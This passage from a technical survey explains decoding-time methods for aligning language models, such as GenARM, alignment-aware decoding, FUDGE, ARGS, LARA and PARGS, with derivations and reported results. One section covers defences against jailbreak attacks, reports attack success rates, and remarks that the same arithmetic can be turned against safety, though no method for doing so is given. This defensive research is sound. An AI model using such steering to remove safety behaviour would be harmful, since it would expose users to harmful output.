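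Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, do without the undesired model. Simply dropping it from the formula would achieve little. In the example, multiplying the base probabilities by the desired model's leaves *fool* at 0.29, because a word can be likely for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. They instead train a language model whose log-probabilities are the rewards:

r(x, y) = Σₜ ln π_r(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

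They call this an autoregressive reward model. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and pushes the sum for the preferred answer above the sum for the rejected one. The decoder then samples from

q(i) ∝ p(i) · π_r(i)^λ

where λ = 1/β. Xu and colleagues report that this matched DPO, and that a 7-billion reward model could steer a 70-billion base model.

They also prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses no generality. For any reward r, the logarithm of the distribution over answers proportional to exp(r) differs from r only by a constant for each prompt. The proof covers only complete answers. Sampling one token at a time can still miss the ideal distribution, because π_r's scores don't account for how the base model would continue.

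To steer toward several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM needs a separate reward model for each goal, and the user sets how much weight each one gets during decoding. *PARM* (2025) replaces these reward models with a single one and mixes parts of its parameters according to the user's chosen weights. *UniARM* (2026) develops the single-model approach further.

### Following the ratio alone

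*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD) takes the reward interpretation furthest. It uses a model trained with DPO and the version from just before that training. At each step, AAD keeps the tokens to which the DPO model gives at least a tenth of its top token's probability, then picks the one with the highest log-ratio of the DPO model's probability to the earlier model's. This is equivalent to applying the tilt to only those tokens and letting λ grow without limit.

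The argument for going so far is that an aligned model inherits preferences from its earlier version. If the earlier version strongly preferred the worse of two answers, the aligned model may still favor that answer even after ideal training at a given β. The log-ratio removes this inherited preference.

The experiments covered six preference datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. DPO used 10% of each training set. Reward models scored the outputs; four datasets used one trained on the full training set, and the other two used an existing one. AAD had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. It won 60% to 99% of comparisons against greedy decoding from the aligned model and 52% to 89% against emulated fine-tuning, which adds the log-ratio to the earlier model's predictions, whereas AAD follows the log-ratio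 alone.

A reward model trained on the same kind of preferences may overestimate how often people prefer AAD. In a human study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 raters made 502 comparisons and preferred AAD to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, compared with a reward-model win rate of 72% for that model size and dataset. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four baselines, the human figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so AAD's lead over greedy decoding is barely distinguishable from chance. Against the other three baselines, including best-of-2, human and reward-model win rates agreed to within three points. With GPT-4 as the judge, AAD usually won, but on one dataset with the smallest Qwen model it won only 44% of comparisons against greedy decoding.

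AAD's gains depend on which model is subtracted and how the aligned model was trained. Subtracting a separate 1-billion-parameter chat model instead of the aligned model's own earlier version gave an average reward of 13.1 on one dataset, compared with 19.3 for AAD. The main experiments updated only small add-on matrices (LoRA). When DPO updated all the weights, the gains shrank and a baseline beat AAD in 4 of 12 cases, probably because the model had already learned more of the preferences, leaving less for decoding to add. With models trained by PPO, AAD improved the reward on two datasets but cut it from 7.2 to 3.0 on a third.

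### Rare tokens and plausibility cut-offs

Ratios are least reliable for tokens that have a very low probability in both models. The training data may contain almost no examples of such a token, so a high ratio could be an accident. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 0.0001 in the base model, 0.0003 in the desired model and 0.00001 in the undesired one. Its ratio is 30, while that of *friend* is 2. At λ = 1 the symbol appears about 0.2% of the time, but at λ = 3 it appears about 35% of the time.

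Choosing by ratio alone can also reject an obviously correct token. Where grammar leaves only one sensible token, both models give it a high probability, so its ratio is close to 1 and an absurd token with a higher ratio can be chosen instead.

Most of these methods therefore include a plausibility cut-off. DExperts applies top-p sampling to the base model before adding the difference, so the difference can't bring back a discarded token. Contrastive decoding also restricts the choice to plausible tokens, and this inspired AAD's rule of keeping only tokens with at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability. In the example, that rule sets the threshold at 0.03 and removes the stray symbol. AAD worked best when the fraction was between about 0.1 and 0.2.

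A cut-off can also remove tokens the steering is meant to introduce. Liu, Han and colleagues steered a large model with a small one fine-tuned on maths problems, and over 99.7% of the steered answers followed the small model's unusual format, which puts four hash signs before the result. The large model had never learned this format, so a cut-off based on its probabilities could have blocked it.

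### Tests against harmful requests

*SafeDecoding* (2024) applies the idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its expert is a copy of the base model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, and decoding moves the base model's probabilities in the expert's direction. SafeDecoding cut the success rates of four kinds of attack from 88–100% to 0–4% on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and from 2–32% to 0–4% on the chat version of Llama 2. A single "universal" expert worked about as well as one made for each model. Attack success rates don't measure refusals of harmless questions, and in Pan and colleagues' comparison, Llama 2 with SafeDecoding refused many such questions.

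Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the older methods in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that already had alignment training. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and used an automated attack to make five versions of each. Attack success is the share of these 1,000 cases in which HarmBench's classifier judged the answer harmful. Refusals are answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the two columns need not add up to 100%.

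| Method | Attack success | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.0% | 27.5% |
| PPLM | 48.5% | 47.0% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| GeDi | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| DExperts | 29.0% | 66.5% |
| DPO | 25.5% | 69.2% |
| SVGT | 18.5% | 75.5% |

SVGT is Chen, Sun and colleagues' own method, which adds a separately trained safety module. Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so SVGT's lead over GeDi and DExperts needs an independent test. The comparison gives no fluency figures for PPLM, GeDi or DExperts. It does show that a formula from 2021 still has a large effect on an aligned model. But DExperts beat a few lines of safety instructions by only eight points, and the instructions need no extra models.

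The arithmetic can also be turned against safety, a risk that Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledge for any method of this kind.

### Extra models and shared vocabularies

Every method here runs at least one model besides the one a user would normally run.

| Method | Models run for each token | What is subtracted | Reported time per token, relative to normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeDi | Base model, and a small model twice | The small model with the undesired label | 1.6 times |
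| Proxy tuning | Base model and two small models | The small untuned model | 2.4 times (13B), 1.5 times (70B) |
| DeRa | Aligned and untuned models | The untuned model | 2 times |
| AAD | Aligned and untuned models | The untuned model | About 2 times |
| GenARM | Base model and reward model | Nothing | Not given; one extra pass |

Running the models in parallel recovers much of the lost time but takes more hardware. In a trial, proxy tuning on three GPUs was about as fast as a directly tuned model on one GPU. If developers use DeRa only to find a good strength and then train one model with the corresponding β, they need to run only that model afterward.

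The two models do not always need to share a vocabulary. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method close to GenARM that works without a shared one. They convert the reward model's most likely tokens into text, split that text again with the base model's tokeniser and carry the probabilities over. The translation is imperfect when a single token in one vocabulary becomes several in the other.

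Proxy tuning is harder to use on closed models because access to them is limited. When Liu, Han and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. On questions about recent news, they raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5% by using a small model they had trained on articles retrieved for those same questions.

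## Favouring tokens by a predicted final score

The log-ratio of two models measures how typical a token is of good text. A prefix scorer estimates something closer to the goal, the value of the text once that token is added. In symbols, the value of an unfinished reply s to a prompt x is

V(x, s) = E[ r(x, y) ]

where r is the reward and the average runs over all the complete replies y that the base model might write from s onwards. V(i) is short for the value after adding token i.

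### Where the exponential comes from

Always taking the token with the highest value would produce the same word every time, so Mudgal and colleagues put value and drift into one objective. The new next-token distribution q should maximise

J(q) = λ Σᵢ q(i) V(i) − KL(q ‖ p)

The guidance strength λ says how many nats of drift one unit of value is worth. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one sum gives

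J(q) = Σᵢ q(i) ln( p(i) exp(λV(i)) / q(i) )

The terms p(i) exp(λV(i)) do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

q*(i) = p(i) exp(λV(i)) / Z

Now replace p(i) exp(λV(i)) in J with Z · q*(i). The factor Z comes out of the sum as ln Z, because the q(i) add up to one, and the rest is another KL divergence:

J(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore q = q*, the tilt. At λ = 2, the example works out as follows.

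| | p | V | exp(2V) | p × exp(2V) | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.95 | 6.69 | 2.67 | 0.59 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| star | 0.20 | 0.90 | 6.05 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| clown | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | | Z = 4.55 | 1 |

The expected value rises from 0.66 to 0.84, with a KL divergence of 0.16 nats from the model's original distribution. No other next-token distribution reaches 0.84 with a smaller divergence. J is 1.52, compared with 1.32 for the unmodified model and 0.98 for always choosing *friend*. At λ = 5, the expected value would be 0.92 and the divergence 0.42 nats.

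### Steering one token or the whole answer

RLHF also maximises reward minus a KL penalty, but over whole answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising the divergence at every step is equivalent to penalising it over the full answer, as long as later steps count as much as earlier ones. The difference therefore comes from V, which assumes that steering stops after the next token and the base model writes the rest, whereas a real decoder keeps steering.

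The exact next-token rule for whole answers follows from the solution given earlier, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(λr), with λ = 1/β. Adding up all the answers that begin with token i gives

q(i) ∝ p(i) · E[ exp(λr) ]

where the base model again writes the continuations. The tilt uses the exponential of an average, and this rule uses the average of an exponential. Taking its logarithm and dividing by λ gives the soft value, which is never lower than V because it puts extra weight on the best continuations. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses soft values in the same way, to split a target for whole answers into next-token distributions.

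In the example, the exact rule at λ = 2 gives 0.54 for *friend*, 0.13 for *fool*, 0.26 for *star* and 0.07 for *clown*. *Fool* keeps more probability than under the tilt because later steering can still make the reply harmless. After *fool*, a decoder that keeps following the exact rule produces a harmless reply 65% of the time, compared with 20% for the base model.

Nobody can compute this rule exactly for real text. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations.

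A model can learn to estimate the soft value, though. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which the soft value can be calculated for any λ. The paper also gives an example where V is misleading. One branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the other, 5% of the base model's continuations earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so its value is only 0.05. A model steered strongly by V always takes the safe branch and gets 0.1. Under the whole-answer optimum, the model takes the risky branch and is then steered towards the continuation that earns 1.

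This counterexample refutes the proposition in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) that tilting by V solves the whole-answer problem. Mudgal and colleagues claim only that it solves the per-token problem.

In practice, the choice between V and the soft value affects drift more than quality. Zhou and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two sets of maths problems. On grade-school problems, Llama 3's accuracy was 69.1% without steering, 77.8% with V and 78.4% with the soft value. The KL divergence was 6.4 nats with V and 2.7 with the soft value. Across all four combinations of model and problem set, the soft value was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than V, with less than half the divergence.

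Those accuracy gains are small enough to have come from other design choices. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a different training loss changed accuracy by 0.9 points on one set of problems and 2.0 on the other, and a second round of data collection added just over a point on each. The gap in drift has a clearer cause, which is that tilting by V favours better tokens too strongly at λ = 10, the strength they used for their own method. If one token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, tilting by V multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by 55, while the exact rule multiplies them by 1.8. A smaller λ reduces the drift from V, but when they varied λ, the soft value still gave higher accuracy for the same divergence.

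### The algorithm as run

Scoring every token in the vocabulary is usually too slow, so most of these decoders take a shortcut. At each step they

1. run the base model and keep its k most probable next tokens,
2. add each of the k tokens to the text so far and score each extended text,
3. add λ times the score to the token's logit and apply the softmax to the k results,
4. draw a token, append it and start again.

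In the experiments below, k ranges from 5 to 200. A token outside the top k is removed, however high its value. Han and colleagues avoid this by giving every unscored token the average value of the scored ones. With k = 2 and λ = 2, this leaves *star* at 0.16 and *clown* at 0.08 in the example, whereas ordinary top-k would remove both.

Scoring k extensions per token takes less computation if the scorer reads strictly from left to right, because it can store its work on the text so far and process only the new token. Deng and Raffel (2023) used GPT-2 Small as such a scorer in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. They estimated that steering GPT-2 Large this way takes 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding, and steering a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA only 1.03 times as much. For their version of Controlled Decoding, Chittepu and colleagues built a scorer that outputs a value for every possible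 next token in one pass.

### What supplies the score

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule. If a is an attribute that the finished text should have, such as formality, then

P(i | text so far, a) ∝ p(i) · P(a | text so far, i)

A small classifier estimates the second factor, and the decoder multiplies the base model's probabilities by that estimate. If the classifier were perfect, this would be the correct rule for sampling only acceptable answers, which gave probabilities of 0.58, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.06 in the running example. That rule is also the limit of the whole-answer rule when the reward is 0 or 1 and λ grows without bound, because the probability of the bad answers falls to zero and the good ones keep their proportions.

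FUDGE would give zero probability to a token that is certain to end in harm, because it multiplies the token's probability by zero, but weighting by exp(λV) always leaves the token some probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 2, this weighting changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 7.4.

Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will meet a requirement, the decoder can favour tokens that help meet it several words later. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" was a plausible next word, but the decoder put "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. FUDGE met all the formal rules on 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for plain GPT-2. The automatic checker passed only 45% of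 Shakespeare's own lines. FUDGE raised perplexity from 44 to 71.

Reward-Augmented Decoding replaces the classifier with a reward model that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and adds λ times that number to the token's logit. Deng and Raffel trained the reward model to predict the finished text's rating from each of its prefixes, and tested the method on toxicity and sentiment.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model for finished answers to unfinished ones. This avoids training a separate scorer, but Hu and colleagues call the resulting signals noisy.

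Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling follow the derivation most closely. Both train a scorer to estimate V for the base model and then apply the tilt.

| Method | What the score estimates | How it changes the probabilities | Tokens scored per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | Chance that the finished text has the attribute | Multiplies by the chance | Top 200 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | Rating of the finished text | Multiplies by exp(λ × score) | Top k, varied |
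| ARGS | Reward of the text so far, as if it were finished | Adds λ × score, then takes the top token or samples | Top 10 |
| Controlled Decoding | V | Multiplies by exp(λV) | All |
| Value Augmented Sampling | V | Multiplies by exp(λV) | Top 20 in the summary test; the rest get the average |

Value Augmented Sampling had the strongest early results. Han and colleagues used it to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA write better summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its summaries won 75% of comparisons against the unsteered model, 60% against PPO, 60% against FUDGE and 49% against best-of-128, which needed at least six times as much computation. The win over PPO is weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe PPO's training as unstable. On chat, where PPO did especially badly, the method beat DPO 55% of the time.

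They also steered GPT-3.5 without access to its weights, by reweighting the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface returned. When the prompt included one worked example, the reweighting raised the rate of correct calls to a home-search tool from 63% to 85%.

### ARGS's first results and later tests

ARGS helped popularise reward-guided decoding as an alternative to RLHF, so people still cite its original results. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then steered it with λ = 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding.

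We can learn little from that percentage, because the same reward model both steered and graded the answers. Also, training on preference pairs determines only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentage without changing any answer.

In a separate evaluation by GPT-4 on 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied 64.3% of comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54.3% with top-k sampling and 55.3% with top-p sampling. Because ties count in its favour and the margin of error is nearly 6 points, the test does not establish an advantage over ordinary sampling. Raising λ helped up to a point, then lowered the reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong steering favours short-term reward at the expense of coherence. On a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

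Rashid and colleagues later compared several methods by average reward on 100 prompts per task.

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | General instructions, Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k sampling, unsteered | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – |

ARGS clearly improved the summaries of a small model. On the larger model, its gain in reward over plain sampling was only 0.19, with a standard error of 0.12 on each figure, while best-of-10 gained 1.33. Grading by reward favours best-of-n, because it selects complete answers by the same kind of score. Still, Mudgal and colleagues found a similar result with their own method. Token-by-token control hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the baselines, and choosing between blocks of text worked much better.

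### Several goals at once

Values are averages, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For two rewards with weights a and b, the value of the combined reward is therefore aV₁ + bV₂, and the tilt becomes

q(i) ∝ p(i) · exp( λ( aV₁(i) + bV₂(i) ) )

Developers can train each scorer separately and choose the weights for each request. Han and colleagues combined scorers for three qualities of a summary: whether the source supports it, whether it covers the main ideas and whether it is concise. All three rewards increased, whereas training with PPO on their sum alternated between favouring different rewards and ended up neglecting one.

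Soft values do not add up this way, because the expected exponential of a sum of rewards depends on how often high rewards occur together. FUDGE can add the logarithms of several classifiers' probabilities, but this is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text. Yang and Klein assumed this when they generated couplets using separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

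Combining scores is easy, but someone has to choose the weights, and goals can conflict. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with another for length, using them to choose among sampled blocks of text instead of reweighting tokens. Steering by the first scorer alone made the replies longer. Adding a length penalty brought them back to about their original length, but they then won fewer comparisons against the base model. The experiment cannot show whether the extra length had carried useful content or the judge model favoured long replies.

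### LARA: calibrating the price of harm

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), replaces hand-tuned weights with a budget. It uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and sets the problem

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where τ is the largest average cost allowed. The standard way to handle such a limit is to put a price μ on each unit of cost and maximise r − μc without the limit. (The paper writes λ for this price.) For any μ, the best distribution over whole answers is again a tilt:

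π_μ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r − μc) / β )

As μ rises, the average cost under π_μ falls at a rate equal to the variance of c divided by β. Since the average cost never increases with μ, a binary search can find the value of μ at which it meets the budget.

The search for the penalty weight μ needs no new text after an initial round of sampling. Chittepu and colleagues took 2,000 prompts, drew 20 answers to each from the base model and scored every answer for reward (r) and cost (c). For each trial value of μ, they weighted each answer by exp((r − μc)/β) and computed the weighted average cost. If this exceeded the limit, they raised μ. To be cautious, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting μ values. Any decoder can then use r − μc as its score.

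They tried a range of budgets with Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20.

| Budget τ | Price μ | Measured average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The replies met every budget that the base model could meet. Close to the limit, the effort required rose sharply, and the last 0.14 of improvement took ten times as much. The numbers on the cost scale have no absolute meaning. The main experiments set τ at −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different average costs. A budget of this kind sets a required improvement over the starting point, so meeting it does not show that a model is safe by any outside standard.

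### Does the guarantee hold?

LARA comes with a theorem that bounds, with high probability, how far the estimated price can be from the ideal one. One term of the bound reflects the use of only K sampled answers per prompt:

B = C · ( g + g²/2 ) / √K, where g = exp( 2(R + ΛC) / β )

R and C are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the cost, and Λ is the highest price the search considers. Setting R, C, Λ and β all to 1 makes g about 55. With K = 20, as in the experiments, B is then about 345. Because the price lies between 0 and 1 at these settings, the theorem applies only if the total error is below a threshold of at most 0.5. Getting B alone below 0.5 would take about 9.5 million answers per prompt. The real costs averaged around −4, so C was at least 4, which makes the bound far worse at the same β. The theorem is correct but gives no guarantee for a calibration of this size.

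Even an exact price would not guarantee that the deployed system meets the budget, because the average cost equals the budget only under π_μ, the tilt over whole answers. Best-of-20 approximates that tilt, but its strength depends on the number of samples, not on β. For decoders that reweight tokens, Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated price a heuristic. The budget also limits only the average cost over prompts like those in the calibration set, so rare but severe failures can fit within it. The evidence for LARA's budget control therefore comes from the sweep over budgets, which covers one 3-billion-parameter model.

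Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate 7-billion-parameter models to grade helpfulness and harm. Among methods that don't change the model's weights, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty for harm had the best balance of the two. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety constraint. Safe-RLHF, which trains the weights under the same kind of budget as LARA, did better still. ARGS and Controlled Decoding produced replies that were less harmful but also less helpful than the base model's.

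With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores for best-of-20 barely changed whether the weight on harmlessness was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised graders. That may partly explain the stable scores, but the same judge rated Controlled Decoding's replies as steadily more harmless as the weight rose. It could evidently detect a change in harmlessness, so the harmlessness of best-of-20's replies may have changed little.

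## Training a scorer for unfinished text

Steering by predicted reward works only if the scores for unfinished text are meaningful, but reward models learn only from finished answers. They are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts the difference in scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the preference data.

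### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give an unfinished answer any score. Their example is a model that scores every unfinished answer 0 and every finished answer correctly. It ranks finished answers perfectly, so further training would not change it. But it is useless for steering, because all candidate tokens get the same score until the last step, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

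The theorem describes what the training loss allows, and a real network may behave differently. A complete short answer often looks like the start of a longer one, so the network has some basis for scoring prefixes. ARGS steers with this kind of reward model, and in Rashid and colleagues' own tests it improved GPT-2's summaries more than purely arbitrary scores could have.

They also compared a real reward model with two human raters on 40 pairs of summaries. They left ten pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, ten pairs each, and the raters picked the more promising summary in each pair. Ignoring ties, the reward model agreed with the raters 80% of the time on whole summaries. On the cut ones it agreed 50%, 43% and 50% of the time, which is about chance. These samples are tiny, and the raters may have been partly guessing when they saw only the first few words.

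### Training on the openings of answers

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, cuts both answers in a preference pair after the same number of tokens and treats the opening of the preferred answer as preferred. For openings of t tokens, the loss is

Lₜ = −E[ ln σ( r(x, w₁…wₜ) − r(x, l₁…lₜ) ) ]

where w is the winning answer and l the losing one. The label is often unfair to a particular opening, since a bad answer can start well. Over many pairs, though, the score should reflect how often answers with such an opening win.

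With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two openings' scores provably gives the probability that the first one's full answer beats the second one's. The proof assumes that such scores exist, which isn't always true. Suppose opening A always leads to a reward of 0, opening C always leads to 2, and opening B leads to −4 or 4 with equal chance. B beats A half the time, so A and B need equal scores. But C beats A 88% of the time and B only 56%, which is impossible if A and B have the same score. In such cases, training can only find the closest fit.

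The method also gives up the link to a single RLHF-trained model. Let πₜ be the distribution that ideal RLHF would produce if every text ended after t tokens and the prefix scorer supplied the reward. PARGS then picks the next token according to

q(yₜ) ∝ πₜ(y₁…yₜ) / πₜ₋₁(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If both distributions came from one model, this ratio would be that model's next-token probability. They generally don't, so the finished text doesn't follow any single RLHF optimum. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the exact rule requires a sum over every possible continuation. A scorer that predicted soft values would avoid the problem, because πₜ would then describe the first t tokens of the same whole-answer optimum for every t. However, training a scorer on preference labels for openings doesn't make it predict soft values.

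GPT-4 compared PARGS with other methods on three tasks. The table gives PARGS's wins, ties and losses in per cent.

| PARGS against | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | General instructions, Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled Decoding | 75 / 0 / 25 | 52 / 8 / 40 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| ARGS | 73 / 0 / 27 | 49 / 11 / 40 | 42 / 23 / 35 |
| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |
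| PPO | 56 / 0 / 44 | – | – |
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |

PARGS's strongest results were on summarization, where its average reward of 2.36 was well above ARGS's 1.57 and level with PPO's 2.41. On dialogue it lost clearly to DPO, and its gain in reward was statistically significant only against plain top-k sampling. Its win over DPO on general instructions is weak evidence for PARGS, because that DPO model had a lower average reward than the unsteered model. Human raters compared PARGS with ARGS only 20 times, and PARGS won nine, tied ten and lost one.

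Training on prefixes takes little compute. For the summaries, Rashid and colleagues sampled twice as many prefixes as there were full examples, and training took about two hours on four GPUs. Raising this to three times as many did not help. During decoding, the scorer rates ten candidates per token. This adds 47% to the computation for Llama 2 7B, whose scorer is about 20 times smaller than the model, but 430% for GPT-2 Large.

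### Four ways to set the target

PARGS learns from preference labels. Most other prefix scorers learn from numerical rewards, and they differ in which quantity they predict at each prefix.

The simplest choice is to copy the final reward to every prefix, as FUDGE does with its attribute labels. Mudgal and colleagues write the loss for a reply y with reward r as

L = ½ Σₜ ( V_θ(y₁…yₜ) − r(y) )²

where V_θ is the scorer's prediction. Every prefix of a harmful reply gets a target of 0, including an innocent first word. Hu and colleagues object that this ignores how much each part contributed, but with enough data the errors average out. The best prediction under squared error is the mean of the targets, and if the base model wrote the replies, the mean over all replies that share a prefix is exactly V.

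This target has high variance because each reply is a single random draw. In the running example, the target is 1 in 95% of replies after *friend* and in 90% after *star*. That gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 220 replies for each word. A neural network needs fewer replies per prefix because it can pool similar prefixes, but long prefixes rarely repeat in a dataset. The estimate is also biased if other models or people wrote the replies, since it describes how they would continue the text.

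Bootstrapping reduces the variance by using the scorer's own predictions one token ahead. In CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues' version, the target for an unfinished reply is

vₜ = Σᵢ p(i) · V_θ(y₁…yₜ, i)

and for a finished reply it is the actual reward. The loss is the same squared difference, with vₜ in place of r(y), and training treats vₜ as fixed during each update. With accurate predictions, the target after "You are such a" is 0.66 whichever word the sampled reply used next.

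This replaces variance with bias. If the scorer wrongly put *friend* at 0.75, the target would fall to 0.58, and the error would spread to earlier prefixes. Most targets are wrong at the start of training, because real rewards enter only at the ends of replies and reach earlier prefixes gradually. CD-Q can learn from replies from any source, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every step. Mudgal and colleagues say a modified version provably converges, though they used the simpler one.

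A rollout avoids training a scorer by finishing the reply and scoring the result. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, do this with a model that already has alignment training:

TQ(s, i) = E[ r(x, y) ], where the aligned model continues from s and i

"Transfer Q Star" argues that V, the expected reward when the unsteered model finishes the text, underrates prefixes because the decoder will keep steering. It instead scores a prefix using completions from an already aligned model, which better approximate what a steered decoder would write. If that model was trained on a different reward, the method reweights the completions to correct for the difference.

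The estimate is biased to the extent that the aligned model falls short of the best possible decoder. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most β times the KL divergence between the ideal model and the original one. The ideal model here always writes the highest-scoring answer. If that answer has 100 tokens and the original model gives each a probability of one half, the divergence is about 69 nats, so the bound is uninformative unless β is very small.

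The scores also have high variance, since their algorithm draws only one completion for each of ten candidate tokens. With the base model's probabilities from the example, a completion after *fool* would be harmless a fifth of the time and could then score as well as one after *friend*. Finishing ten candidates at every step also takes a great deal of computation, since a 100-token reply requires generating about 49,500 extra tokens.

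In GPT-4 evaluations, Transfer Q* matched or beat DPO on 70–77% of prompts in three set-ups. The method reweights the DPO model's own tokens, so this comparison measures what rollouts add to an aligned model. Transfer Q* also matched or beat Controlled Decoding in 65–67% of comparisons, but Chakraborty and colleagues approximated that method without its trained scorer.

Hu and colleagues instead ask only that the predictions average out to the reward over the whole reply:

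L = ( (1/T) Σₜ V_θ(y₁…yₜ) − r(y) )²

where T is the number of tokens. They call this the aggregate value-matching loss. It allows a harmful phrase to score lower than the text around it without the cost of rollouts. It needs only one reward per reply, and Hu and colleagues trained on existing datasets.

But this loss brings back the ambiguity that Rashid and colleagues identified. The loss is zero even if a scorer gives every unfinished prefix 0 and the finished reply T times its reward, while the true values usually give a nonzero loss. For example, suppose a two-token reply is equally likely to turn out good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0) after its first token. The true values are 0.5 after the first token and 1 or 0 after the second, so they average 0.75 or 0.25 instead of matching the reward of 1 or 0. The loss doesn't force useful differences between tokens, so these must come from how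 the network generalises, and experiments are needed to show whether that works.

### How well the scorers predict

Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on pairs of dialogue answers that people had ranked, 1,500 from the training set and 1,500 held out.

| | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward model | 0.804 | 0.709 |
| Copied reward (FUDGE loss) | 0.632 | 0.629 |
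| Bootstrapping (CD-Q) | 0.624 | 0.631 |

Chance is 0.5, so the scorers keep about 60% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. All the answers were complete, which is the easiest case for a prefix scorer because no text is left to predict. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient. The scorers did no better on the training pairs, so overfitting is not the problem. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data.

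The two losses performed equally well here, but not when the reward was the length of the reply. The scorer trained on copied rewards then made much noisier predictions of length than CD-Q did, which is consistent with the variance argument. It also did worse at choosing between sampled blocks of text.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a scorer helps during decoding, which accuracy on finished answers does not show. They steered every token of two small base models' replies to 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval. A separate reward model graded the replies. Higher grades are better, but their units have no absolute meaning.

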